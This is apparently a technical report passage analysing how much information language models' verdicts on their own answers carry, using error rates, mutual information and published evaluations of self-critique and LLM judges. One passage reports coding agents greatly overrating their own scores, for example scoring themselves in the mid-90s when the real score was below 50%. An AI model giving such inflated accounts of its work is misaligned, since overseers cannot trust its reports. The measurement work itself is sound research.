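*Applications of information theory in plant disease management* (2008) solves the equivalent equation for p to assess predictors of crop disease. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.141, so q ≈ 0.468 and p = (q − α)/J ≈ 0.49. The capacity is 0.459 bits, the most that a single verdict from this evaluator can supply on average, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. A perfect evaluator supplies 1 bit at a base rate of 0.50.

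In Shannon's theory, capacity is the highest rate at which an engineer can send messages with almost no errors by choosing and encoding the inputs. That use does not carry over to self-critique, but capacity is still a useful upper limit on the information a critique supplies when the base rate is unknown. The amount supplied in a particular case can be far lower. For example, the evaluator with a capacity of 0.459 bits supplies a fifth of that when 95% of the answers are right.

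Capacity is the highest mutual information that can be reached by varying the base rate while the error rates, α and β, stay fixed. *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors* notes that Metz and colleagues distinguished it from the highest mutual information that a system can reach by changing its threshold. Changing the threshold, such as the confidence above which a model accepts its own answer, changes α and β while the base rate stays the same. A developer can usually change only the threshold.

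### One-sided errors

Users can fully trust an evaluator's rejections if it has no false negatives (correct answers rejected), and its acceptances if it has no false positives (wrong answers accepted).

In the example of 100 answers, 40 of them right, two evaluators can both have a J of 0.75 but provide different amounts of information. With α = 0 and β = 0.25, the evaluator accepts 30 answers, all right. The 70 it rejects include the other 10 right ones, so a rejected answer has a 14% chance of being right. The verdict provides 0.557 bits. With α = 0.25 and β = 0, the evaluator accepts all 40 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 73% chance of being right. The 45 it rejects are all wrong, and the verdict provides 0.506 bits.

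Both provide more than the original evaluator's 0.446 bits. The original has the same J but leaves some doubt after either verdict. Accuracy again gives a misleading ranking, because the original evaluator is right 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the one with no false negatives.

The advantage of one-sided errors depends on the base rate:

| Error rates (J = 0.75) | 5% right | 40% right | 50% right | 95% right |
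|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0.25 | 66% | 57% | 55% | 33% |
| α = 0.25, β = 0 | 33% | 52% | 55% | 66% |
| α = 0.10, β = 0.15 | 35% | 46% | 46% | 33% |

False positives do more harm when few answers are right, and false negatives do more harm when most are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are right and the evaluator makes only one kind of error, at a rate of 25%. With false positives, it accepts about 238 wrong answers along with the 50 right ones. With false negatives, it rejects about 12 right answers, but everything it accepts is right. When 950 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same false negative rate leads it to reject about 238 right answers along with the 50 wrong ones.

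The odds give the same result. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − β)/α, which Aksu calls the verifier's discrimination (a different quantity from J). This ratio is infinite, 4 and 8.5 for the three evaluators in the table. When right answers are rare, a verdict is mainly useful for finding them, and a small α raises the ratio far more than a small β can. A rejection multiplies the odds by β/(1 − α), and a small β lowers this factor in the same way.

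Computer security is an extreme case, because attacks are a tiny share of network traffic. In *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues use the same retained fraction to rate systems that detect attacks. Here an attack corresponds to a right answer and an alarm to an acceptance. When one event in 100,000 is an attack, a system with both error rates at 10% retains 14% of the information. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises this to 31%, while the same cut in the false negative rate raises it only to 18%.

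Gu and colleagues also describe a choice between two detector settings with the same J, 0.70. The first catches 80% of attacks and raises false alarms on 10% of normal events, and the second catches 90% with false alarms on 20%. If 5% of events were attacks, the retained fraction would be 31% for the first setting and 27% for the second. If 95% were attacks, the figures would swap. The difference is small because neither setting eliminates either kind of error.

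A strong language model that checks its own answers is at the opposite extreme from an attack detector, because most of its answers are right. If 95% of its answers are correct, and it accepts 10% of the wrong ones (α = 0.10) and rejects 15% of the correct ones (β = 0.15), its critiques retain 33% of the information about correctness. Reducing α to 0.01 raises this to only 43%, while reducing β to 0.015 instead raises it to 68%.

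## Estimating the error rates and the information from data

The calculations so far took α, β and p as known. For a real model, we have to estimate them by checking a sample of answers and comparing the results with the evaluator's verdicts.

### Counting from a labelled sample

The simplest method is to draw answers at random, determine whether each one is right, and fill in the same four cells as in the table of 100 answers. These counts give estimates of p, α and β, which can be put into the shorter formula to calculate the mutual information in bits.

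Wrong answers are scarce when the model is good. If 95% of its answers are right, finding 50 wrong ones takes about 1,000 labels. Labelling more of the rejected answers, where most of the mistakes should be, saves effort but distorts the estimated error rates. Suppose the evaluator from the example has judged a large batch and accepted 40% of it, and a reviewer labels 40 accepted and 40 rejected answers. About 34 of the accepted answers and 4 of the rejected ones will be right. Calculating the error rates directly from these counts gives α = 6/42 = 14% and β = 4/38 = 11%, when the true rates are 10% and 15%.

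The labels are still usable, because each group of 40 is a fair sample of its own verdict. They show that 85% of accepted answers and 10% of rejected ones are right. Weighting these by how often the evaluator gives each verdict recovers everything:

p = 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.40

α = 0.40 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.10

β = 0.60 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.15.

### Converting precision, recall and accuracy

Many papers report precision and recall instead of α and β. If "correct" is the positive class, recall is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, so β = 1 − recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. It depends on the base rate, so p is needed to get from precision to α:

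α = [p/(1 − p)] × recall × (1 − precision)/precision.

If "error" is the positive class, recall is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects, and precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Then α = 1 − recall, and

β = [(1 − p)/p] × recall × (1 − precision)/precision.

Some papers give both error rates and the accuracy but leave out the base rate. Since accuracy is p(1 − β) + (1 − p)(1 − α), the base rate is

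p = (accuracy − 1 + α)/(α − β).

This is unreliable when the two error rates are close and fails when they are equal, because accuracy is then the same at every base rate.

### Do verifier models retain 75–85%?

Yang and colleagues give a figure of 75–85% for well-calibrated verifier models, which can be checked against their own measurements. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, their verifier had a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 86.6%. The base rate used here is 83.6%, the share of these problems that the model that wrote the answers solves on its own.

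This calculation treats "correct" as the positive class. Of 1,000 answers, 836 are right, and the verifier accepts 86.6% of those, or 724. Its precision is 94.0%, so it must accept 770 answers in total, including 46 of the 164 wrong ones. The error rates are therefore α ≈ 0.28 for accepting wrong answers and β ≈ 0.13 for rejecting right ones. The verdict supplies 0.162 of the 0.644 bits needed to determine whether an answer is correct, or 25%.

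If "error" is the positive class, the same two percentages imply a much better verifier. It rejects 142 of the 164 wrong answers and only 9 of the 836 right ones, so α ≈ 0.13 and β ≈ 0.01. The verdict then retains 69% of the information about whether the answer is correct.

The results depend on the base rate. The 83.6% used here comes from a plain prompt, but the verifier judged answers from prompts that gave the model three different roles, so the base rate for those answers may differ.

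| Base rate | Retained if "correct" is positive | Retained if "error" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 66% |
| 0.836 | 25% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 72% |

None of these reaches 75%. With "correct" as the positive class, a precision of 94% is impressive only if the base rate is well below 94%, because an evaluator that accepted every answer would have a precision equal to the base rate.

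Two details suggest that "correct" is the positive class. First, the verifier's report stores its verdict in a field called "is_correct". Second, Yang and colleagues found that reviewers who had read the verifier's report misjudged answers on GSM8K 17.5% of the time. The verifier's overall error rate would be 15.8% if "correct" is the positive class and 3.1% if "error" is. Reviewers can add mistakes of their own. On a programming benchmark, where they saw complete test results, they still misjudged 5.8% of answers. But adding 5.8% to 3.1% gives only about 9%, so the 17.5% is much easier to explain if the verifier's error rate is 15.8%.

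At a base rate of 0.836, a critique with the error rates assumed for self-critique (α = 0.10 and β = 0.15) would retain 40% of the information about whether the answer is correct. So the verifier, which was supposed to be the better source, probably supplies less information than this hypothetical critique. This test covers only the verifier's yes-or-no verdict. The verifier also returns a confidence score and a list of errors, so its full report could carry more information.

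### Correcting an accuracy score

Developers often use one model to grade another and report the share of answers it accepts as the graded model's accuracy. That share is biased unless the evaluator's errors happen to cancel. The earlier formula for the acceptance rate, q, simplifies to α + pJ. Solving for p gives

p = (acceptance rate − α)/(1 − β − α).

Papers on the subject usually write this p as θ. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language models. If the evaluator in the example accepts 55% of a new batch, the corrected accuracy is (0.55 − 0.10)/0.75 = 60%.

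Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the acceptance rate. If that rate is off by 2 percentage points, the corrected accuracy is off by 2.7 points when J is 0.75 and by 10 points when J is 0.20. Errors in the estimates of α and β grow in the same way. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance for the corrected accuracy. With M verdicts, n₁ labelled right answers and n₀ labelled wrong ones, it is

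(1/J²) × [q(1 − q)/M + p²β(1 − β)/n₁ + (1 − p)²α(1 − α)/n₀],

where q is the acceptance rate. More verdicts shrink only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels.

Suppose the evaluator in the example judges 1,000 answers, and we estimate its error rates from 50 right and 50 wrong answers labelled by people. The standard error of the corrected accuracy is 4.8 percentage points. Labelling 100 random answers and counting the right ones, without the evaluator, would give a standard error of 4.9 points. If α and β are both 0.40, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is 26 points, which makes it almost useless.

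Choi and colleagues tested how often using a model as an evaluator reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which is text only, and eight answered questions from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Each model then judged the answers of the other seven, but never its own, which gave 56 pairs per benchmark. The evaluator saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. This count is generous because it assumes unlimited free verdicts and leaves out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to label. When the price of the verdicts was included, each of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

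Accuracy was a poor guide to which pairs of judge and judged model would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro correctly, but using it would take four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 is right on 80.5% of those questions, so accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which had an accuracy of 89% and needed about a third fewer labels than direct checking.

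An evaluator can be informative without saving labels. When the base rate is 0.50 and the two error rates are equal, it saves labels only if each error rate is below 14.6%, which corresponds to a retained fraction above 40%. If it never accepts a wrong answer, a retained fraction of 31% is enough.

For GPT-5.5 as an evaluator on MMMU-Pro, Choi and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.700, a sensitivity of 0.844 and a false positive rate of 0.402. These seem to be pooled over the seven models it judged. The base rate follows from the formula above:

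p = (0.700 − 1 + 0.402)/(0.402 − 0.156) ≈ 0.41.

Its verdicts therefore supply about 0.151 of 0.979 bits, or 15%.

People can also directly label a sample of the answers whose accuracy is in question. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by the confidence it had stated, sampled from each group, and weighted the results by group size. Because of the weighting, the accuracy estimate is valid even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when larger groups received proportionally more labels, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence reduced the error slightly with proportional allocation but increased it with equal allocation.

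### How many labels an estimate needs

A share x estimated from n answers has a standard error of √[x(1 − x)/n]. If an evaluator accepts 5 of 50 wrong answers, the estimate α = 0.10 has a standard error of 0.042, and its 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.21.

To carry this through to the retained fraction, take the slope of the mutual information with respect to α:

(1 − p) × {log₂[(1 − q)/q] − log₂[(1 − α)/α]}.

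In the example this is −1.55 bits, so each extra percentage point of α lowers the information by about 0.016 bits, or 1.6 points of the retained fraction. A standard error of 0.042 in α therefore produces a standard error of 6.8 points in the retained fraction. Estimating β from 50 right answers adds a similar amount of uncertainty, and together they give a standard error of 9.3 points. With 100 labels and a known base rate, if the estimated retained fraction is 46%, the true value could easily be anywhere from 28% to 64%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 2,200 labels.

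Small samples are most misleading when they contain no errors. If an evaluator accepts none of 50 wrong answers, the estimate of α is zero, but the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. With β = 0.15 and a base rate of 0.40, the retained fraction would be 70% if α were zero and 53% if it were 6%. The retained fraction falls fastest as the error rate first rises above zero, and a small sample is likely to miss errors that rare.

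The estimate of mutual information is also too high on average. Even an evaluator that tosses a coin will, by chance, accept slightly more right answers than wrong ones in a given sample, or slightly fewer. Either imbalance counts as positive information, so the errors cannot cancel. For an uninformative verdict, φ² averages about 1/N in a sample of N answers. Putting that into the approximation φ²/(2 ln 2) gives a bias of about

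1/(2N ln 2) bits.

The excess is about the same when the verdict is informative, as long as no cell of the table is nearly empty. With 100 answers it is 0.007 bits, which is small compared with a standard error of 0.09 bits. It matters more for weak evaluators. An evaluator with error rates of 40% supplies 0.028 bits at a base rate of 0.40, and an estimate from 50 answers would be 50% too high on average.

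The bias grows with the number of possible verdicts. If a model gives one of ten confidence levels instead of a yes or no, the bias is nine times as large, or 0.065 bits with 100 answers. One remedy is to subtract the expected bias. Another is to shuffle the verdicts among the answers many times, which destroys any real connection between them, and calculate how much information the formula still gives.

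### Mixing easy and hard questions

More labels do not help if the sample mixes questions on which the evaluator behaves differently. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of the answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right, and the evaluator accepts every answer to the easy questions and rejects every answer to the hard ones. Over the whole set, α and β are both 0.10 and the verdict retains 53% of the information. Within either half it retains nothing, because every answer gets the same verdict. The 53% is therefore correct only for someone who cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, since anyone who can would learn nothing from the critique.

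Pooling can also hide information. Suppose there are two groups of questions of equal size, half the answers in each are right, and the evaluator is perfect on one group but tosses a coin on the other. On average, its verdicts then provide 50% of the information needed to tell whether an answer is right. The pooled error rates are both 0.25, which gives only 19%. Recovering the other 31 percentage points requires knowing which group each question belongs to.

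Real evaluators vary this much. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models judge the answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives J with 95% intervals.

| Subject | Evaluator | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) |
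| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) |

In biology, both evaluators were far better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers, the interval includes zero, so its verdicts may have carried no information about whether those answers were correct.

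Differences like these can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A is right 50% of the time and model B 55%, and β is 0.20 for both, but the evaluator accepts 40% of A's wrong answers and only 20% of B's. It therefore accepts 60% of A's answers and 53% of B's. If a developer measures the error rates on A and uses them for both models, A's corrected accuracy is the true 50%, but B's is (0.53 − 0.40)/0.40 = 32.5%, which makes the better model appear much worse. Fiedler found such a reversal in the biology data, with a confidence interval that excluded the true answer. In simulations with a J of 0.30 for one model and 0.60 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than no correction.

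Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. Even if it could be, that doesn't justify using the same error rates across models, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Each of these estimates assumes that the reference labels are correct. Marking right answers as wrong distorts the estimates most when wrong answers are rare. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 answers are right and the evaluator has α = 0.10 and β = 0.15. If the labels mark 2% of the right answers as wrong, those 19 are counted with the 50 wrong answers. The evaluator accepts 5 of the 50 and about 16 of the 19, so the estimate of α rises from 10% to 31%, and the estimate of the retained fraction falls from 33% to 19%.

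Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can outnumber those of a strong model. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine 98 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on which a grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. The question or its reference answer was defective in 86 cases, the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer in 4, and the model had made a mistake in only 8. Not all of the model's answers in the 86 cases were right, since an ambiguous question may have no single right answer. Because the physicists looked only at answers marked wrong, the audit could not find wrong answers that the grader had marked right.

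Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the evaluator's verdicts can only lower the measured number of bits. But if the labels and the evaluator are wrong about the same answers, their agreement looks like accuracy, and the estimate can be too high. Choi and colleagues show how to recover an evaluator's true error rates from imperfect human labels. Their method requires the labellers' error rates and assumes that, given whether an answer is correct, the labellers' mistakes are independent of the evaluator's. The labellers' error rates cannot be estimated from one label per answer, so some answers need several labels or an expert's ruling.

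Reference solutions can be wrong even when experts wrote them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions from the physicists who contributed them. GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have failed several. When the contributors looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Before the corrections, an evaluator that rightly accepted those answers would have been recorded as making false positives. After the corrections, Astra had 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web. That leaves one wrong answer from which to estimate α, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1.

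## Error rates measured when models judge their own answers

Language models that judge their own answers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, accepted 98% of its right answers to trivia questions and 68% of its wrong ones. Few studies publish both how often a model accepts its own wrong answers and how often it rejects its right ones. The newest studies, which test the strongest models, mostly report scores or confidence ratings instead.

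### Recent models and their own code

*AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents estimate their own scores on ProgramBench, a benchmark that grades software with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points. On several runs, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

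The estimates of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had little correlation with how well they did on each task. This is a bigger problem than a constant error in either direction, which a user who knew about it could subtract. The two newer models could also misjudge how badly they had failed. After poor runs on the source code of the PHP language, both correctly reported that the work had gone badly but estimated their scores at about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

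Other studies measure how well a model's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer is rated higher than a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When Kaddour and colleagues had each model review patches it had written, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 tasks, none of these is clearly better than guessing. If the ratings of working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means J is at most 0.11, which would retain about 1% of the information.

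A reviewer that accepted every patch it rated 0.7 or higher would have an α of 72%, averaged over the three models. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced this to 45%, but a lower α is no improvement if β rises correspondingly. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered ratings about equally on working patches (0.11) and failing ones (0.12), so it didn't help distinguish them. For the other two models, ratings fell more on failing patches, but the difference could be due to chance.

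*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers a harder case, programs that pass their tests but are still wrong. Ratings by Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5-Pro of its own programs separated these from correct programs with an AUROC of 0.64. On the same bell-curve assumption, J would be at most about 0.20. These figures may overstate how well the model recognises its own mistakes. Roughly four-fifths of the wrong programs had no correct program for the same task to compare with, so the model may have recognised tasks with weak tests instead. Its AUROC was 0.79 on programs by a much smaller model, but the two sets of programs differed, so the gap doesn't show that a model's own errors are harder for it to spot.

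### Verdicts on mathematical proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides both error rates for models stronger than Gemma. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts then spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps of 200 proofs, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. They judged 58% of the steps to be right, but only 42 of the 200 proofs to be right throughout.

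The same three models then judged every step of every proof. A proof counted as accepted only if the model accepted all its steps. The retained fractions below use base rates of 0.58 for steps and 0.21 for whole proofs.

| Evaluator | Judging | α | β | J | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Steps | 21% | 6% | 0.73 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | Whole proofs | 6% | 14% | 0.79 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Steps | 21% | 12% | 0.67 | 36% |
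| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole proofs | 9% | 19% | 0.71 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Steps | 56% | 3% | 0.41 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Whole proofs | 41% | 2% | 0.56 | 26% |

GPT-5 and Gemini accept wrong steps more often than they reject right ones, but they reject correct whole proofs more often than they accept flawed ones. This is because the evaluator rejects a proof if it rejects any step. A flawed proof usually contains several wrong steps, so the evaluator can miss some and still reject it, but one mistaken rejection is enough to fail a correct proof. The rates for whole proofs are less certain. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 42 correct proofs, so its true rate of rejecting correct proofs (β) could be anywhere from about 7% to 28%.

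GPT-5's verdicts on steps retain 46%, which happens to match the figure Yang and colleagues calculated from assumed error rates. The match does not confirm their figure for self-critique, because the rates in the table combine proofs by all three models.

Pandit and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to accept correct proof steps that they had written themselves. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but 85% of GPT-5's. Gemini was also worst at catching errors in its own proofs, but those errors may just have been hard to find, since GPT-5 had the most trouble with them too. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical images, adjusts for differences in difficulty, and all six of its evaluators still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

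Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, each model's judgments of its own steps were correct more often than the steps themselves. They interpret this as evidence that checking is easier than solving. But a model that accepted every step would judge correctly exactly as often as its steps were correct, so even slightly informative judgments could produce this result.

### Sensitivity and the bias towards "yes"

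Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions without giving any reasoning. A second prompt showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct, allowing only the letter Y or N. The base rate was 0.755, so with α = 0.68 and β = 0.02,

J = 1 − 0.68 − 0.02 = 0.30

I(Q;σ) = 0.448 − 0.107 − 0.222 ≈ 0.120 bits.

The model's verdict removes 15% of the 0.803 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. A "yes" raises the chance that the answer is right only from 76% to 82%, while a "no" lowers it to 16%. These rates are for one-letter verdicts, and a model that could reason before judging might do better.

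The study describes the verdicts with two numbers from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. The theory assumes that the evaluator has an internal score for each answer and accepts those above a threshold. The scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the centres. In terms of the error rates,

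d′ = z(1 − β) − z(α)

c = −½[z(1 − β) + z(α)],

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. A negative c means that the evaluator leans towards accepting. The example evaluator with α = 0.10 and β = 0.15 has a d′ of 2.32 and a c of 0.12, a slight lean towards rejection. For Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues report a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34, a strong lean towards "yes".

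Moving the threshold changes J but not d′. If Gemma's threshold were at the midpoint, a d′ of 1.67 would make both error rates about 20%. J would double to 0.60, and the verdict would retain 26% of the information instead of 15%. Accuracy would not show this improvement, since it would fall from 82% to 80%.

This estimate assumes bell curves, and a single pair of error rates is not enough to test that assumption. A d′ of 1.67 implies an AUROC of 0.88, but Gemma's stated confidence in its answers had an AUROC of only 0.74. This gap gives some reason to doubt the assumption, but it could also arise because the verdict and the stated confidence rely on different information.

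Gemma detected errors better when another model had written them. GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and the prompt called each one "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer". On plausible wrong answers, d′ was 2.57 and c was −0.78, which implies that Gemma accepted about 31% of them. On answers from unrelated subjects, d′ was 5.08 and c was −0.14, which implies that it accepted about 1%. These results don't prove that Gemma favours its own work, because a model usually finds its own wrong answers plausible, and they may be harder to reject no matter who the prompt says wrote them.

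### Information lost between the model's state and its verdict

Kumaran and colleagues also recorded Gemma's activations at the line break directly after the answer, before the model had processed the request to check it. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict Gemma's later verdict from these numbers. The probe's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a predictor that combined whether the answer was correct, Gemma's stated confidence, and the probability it had assigned to the words of its answer. For wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the other predictor 0.715.

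The study calls this predicting error detection, meaning that the probe predicts which errors the model will flag rather than which answers are wrong. The probe's success shows that the model's verdict is largely settled before anyone asks for it. In a further experiment that supports this, replacing the answer's representation with an average reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of the loss.

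A verdict that depends only on the model's internal state cannot contain more information about correctness than that state does, but it can contain less. Some of the evidence for such a loss comes from Gemma's second attempts. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. A probe on its activations predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's confidence and the strength of its verdict did no better than chance. The activations therefore contained some information about which errors Gemma could fix that its outputs did not reveal, but not much, since an AUROC of 0.614 is low.

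Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used probes to predict whether answers were correct. They studied the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. On questions about subjects that appeared only once in that data, a probe of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 82%, while the model's judgments of its own answers were right 48% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 84% and 67%. On academic questions, the larger model's own judgments scored 84% and the probe 71%. Ye and colleagues caution against comparing different metrics directly, and the probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers. Still, the results suggest that smaller models' judgments about rare facts miss much of the information in their activations, and that larger models miss less.

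### Why stronger models gain less from checking themselves

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had each evaluator model judge its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. They tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. The paper plots the error rates without listing them, so J cannot be calculated.

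Its main measure is verifier gain, the evaluator's precision minus the solver's accuracy. This is how much an acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right. In this report's symbols,

gain = P(Q = 1 | σ = "correct") − p = p(1 − p)J / q,

where q is the share of answers accepted. For the evaluator with α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, the gain at a base rate of 0.40 is 0.85 − 0.40 = 45 points. Verifier gain ignores what a rejection reveals, because Lu and colleagues designed it for a procedure that discards rejected answers and samples new ones until the evaluator accepts one.

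The measure predicted the results of such resampling well across 144 pairs of models, but it can be misleading when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a solver always gets half the questions right and almost never gets the other half right, and the evaluator accepts all the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Precision is 83%, which suggests a gain of 33 points. But resampling on the hard questions will eventually produce a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts, so accuracy stays close to 50%.

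Gains were smallest for self-verification and largest for cross-family verification. More accurate solvers did not gain more from self-verification. The base rate p could explain part of the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification, because the gain can never exceed 1 − p. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, while the other families include weaker solvers. With the same error rates, the example evaluator gains 9 points at a base rate of 0.90, a fifth of its gain at 0.40.

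Stronger solvers also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, which the base rate does not directly explain. This share fell slightly when they judged answers from other model families. Strong models may accept more of their own errors because they make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where errors are difficult to find. Pandit and colleagues similarly found that all three of their evaluators caught the weakest proof writer's errors most easily. Lu and colleagues instead point to similarity, because evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own. But strong models also resemble each other because they reach the same right answers, so similarity is hard to separate from ability.

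Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. To test this, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models also gained least from self-verification.

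The explanation is plausible, since a model that has already removed the errors it can recognise would be left with those it cannot. But the evidence for it is weak, because it covers only four model families, and the two that used these phrases were also the stronger solvers, with less room for gain. The phrases also don't show whether a check found anything. The Qwen2.5 results count against the explanation, because training the base models to follow instructions and reason made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification, even though the trained models almost never used the phrases. A better test would compare DeepSeek's solutions with and without such checks on questions of equal difficulty.

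### The early negative results

In 2023 and 2024, several studies concluded that models could not correct their own reasoning. According to Kaddour and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to do so without outside feedback and often became less accurate after trying. Stechly and colleagues found that self-critique caused large drops in performance on planning tasks. However, Kumaran and colleagues point to Self-Refine, a 2023 method that improved results by having a model repeatedly revise its own output.

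Most of these studies measured accuracy after revision, which depends on more than the model's verdict on its first answer. Accuracy falls if a model makes more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, even if its verdicts are informative. The wording of the request also affects the result. In one of the negative studies, models were told "are you sure, think again", which encourages them to change right answers.

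Gemma's newer results show how self-correction can help even when the model's verdict on its own answers is weak. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. It had rejected only 2% of its right answers, so it had few chances to replace them with wrong ones. It changed about half of its wrong answers, and a third of the new answers were right, which accounts for the improvement. Some of the gain may have come from reasoning, which the prompt for the first answer forbade but the second answers often included.

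The strongest models have also become much better at finding errors. On the proofs in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1 rejected 14% of wrong steps, while GPT-5, released a few months later, rejected 79%. But finding more errors does not guarantee that a model can fix its own. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li (2026), who found that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, whose remaining mistakes are harder to fix.

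### What varies most

On the same proof steps, GPT-5's verdicts retain 46% of the information about correctness and GPT-4.1's only 4%. Nearly all of the difference comes from α, since GPT-4.1 accepts 98% of right steps but also 86% of wrong ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models judging proofs from existing benchmarks. On average, small open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (The paper calls an accepted flawed proof a false negative.) Average J ranged from 0.53 for Qwen3.5-35B to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

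The task also matters. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems than on factual questions. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed grid, but checking a fact requires knowing it. Ye and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B judged its own answers with 84% accuracy on academic material from its training data, and with about 54% accuracy on news from after its release. Giving every answer the same verdict would have been about as accurate in both cases. The model answered 83% of the academic questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been 83% accurate. It answered only 44% of the news questions correctly, which the researchers had selected for difficulty, so rejecting every answer would have been 56% accurate.

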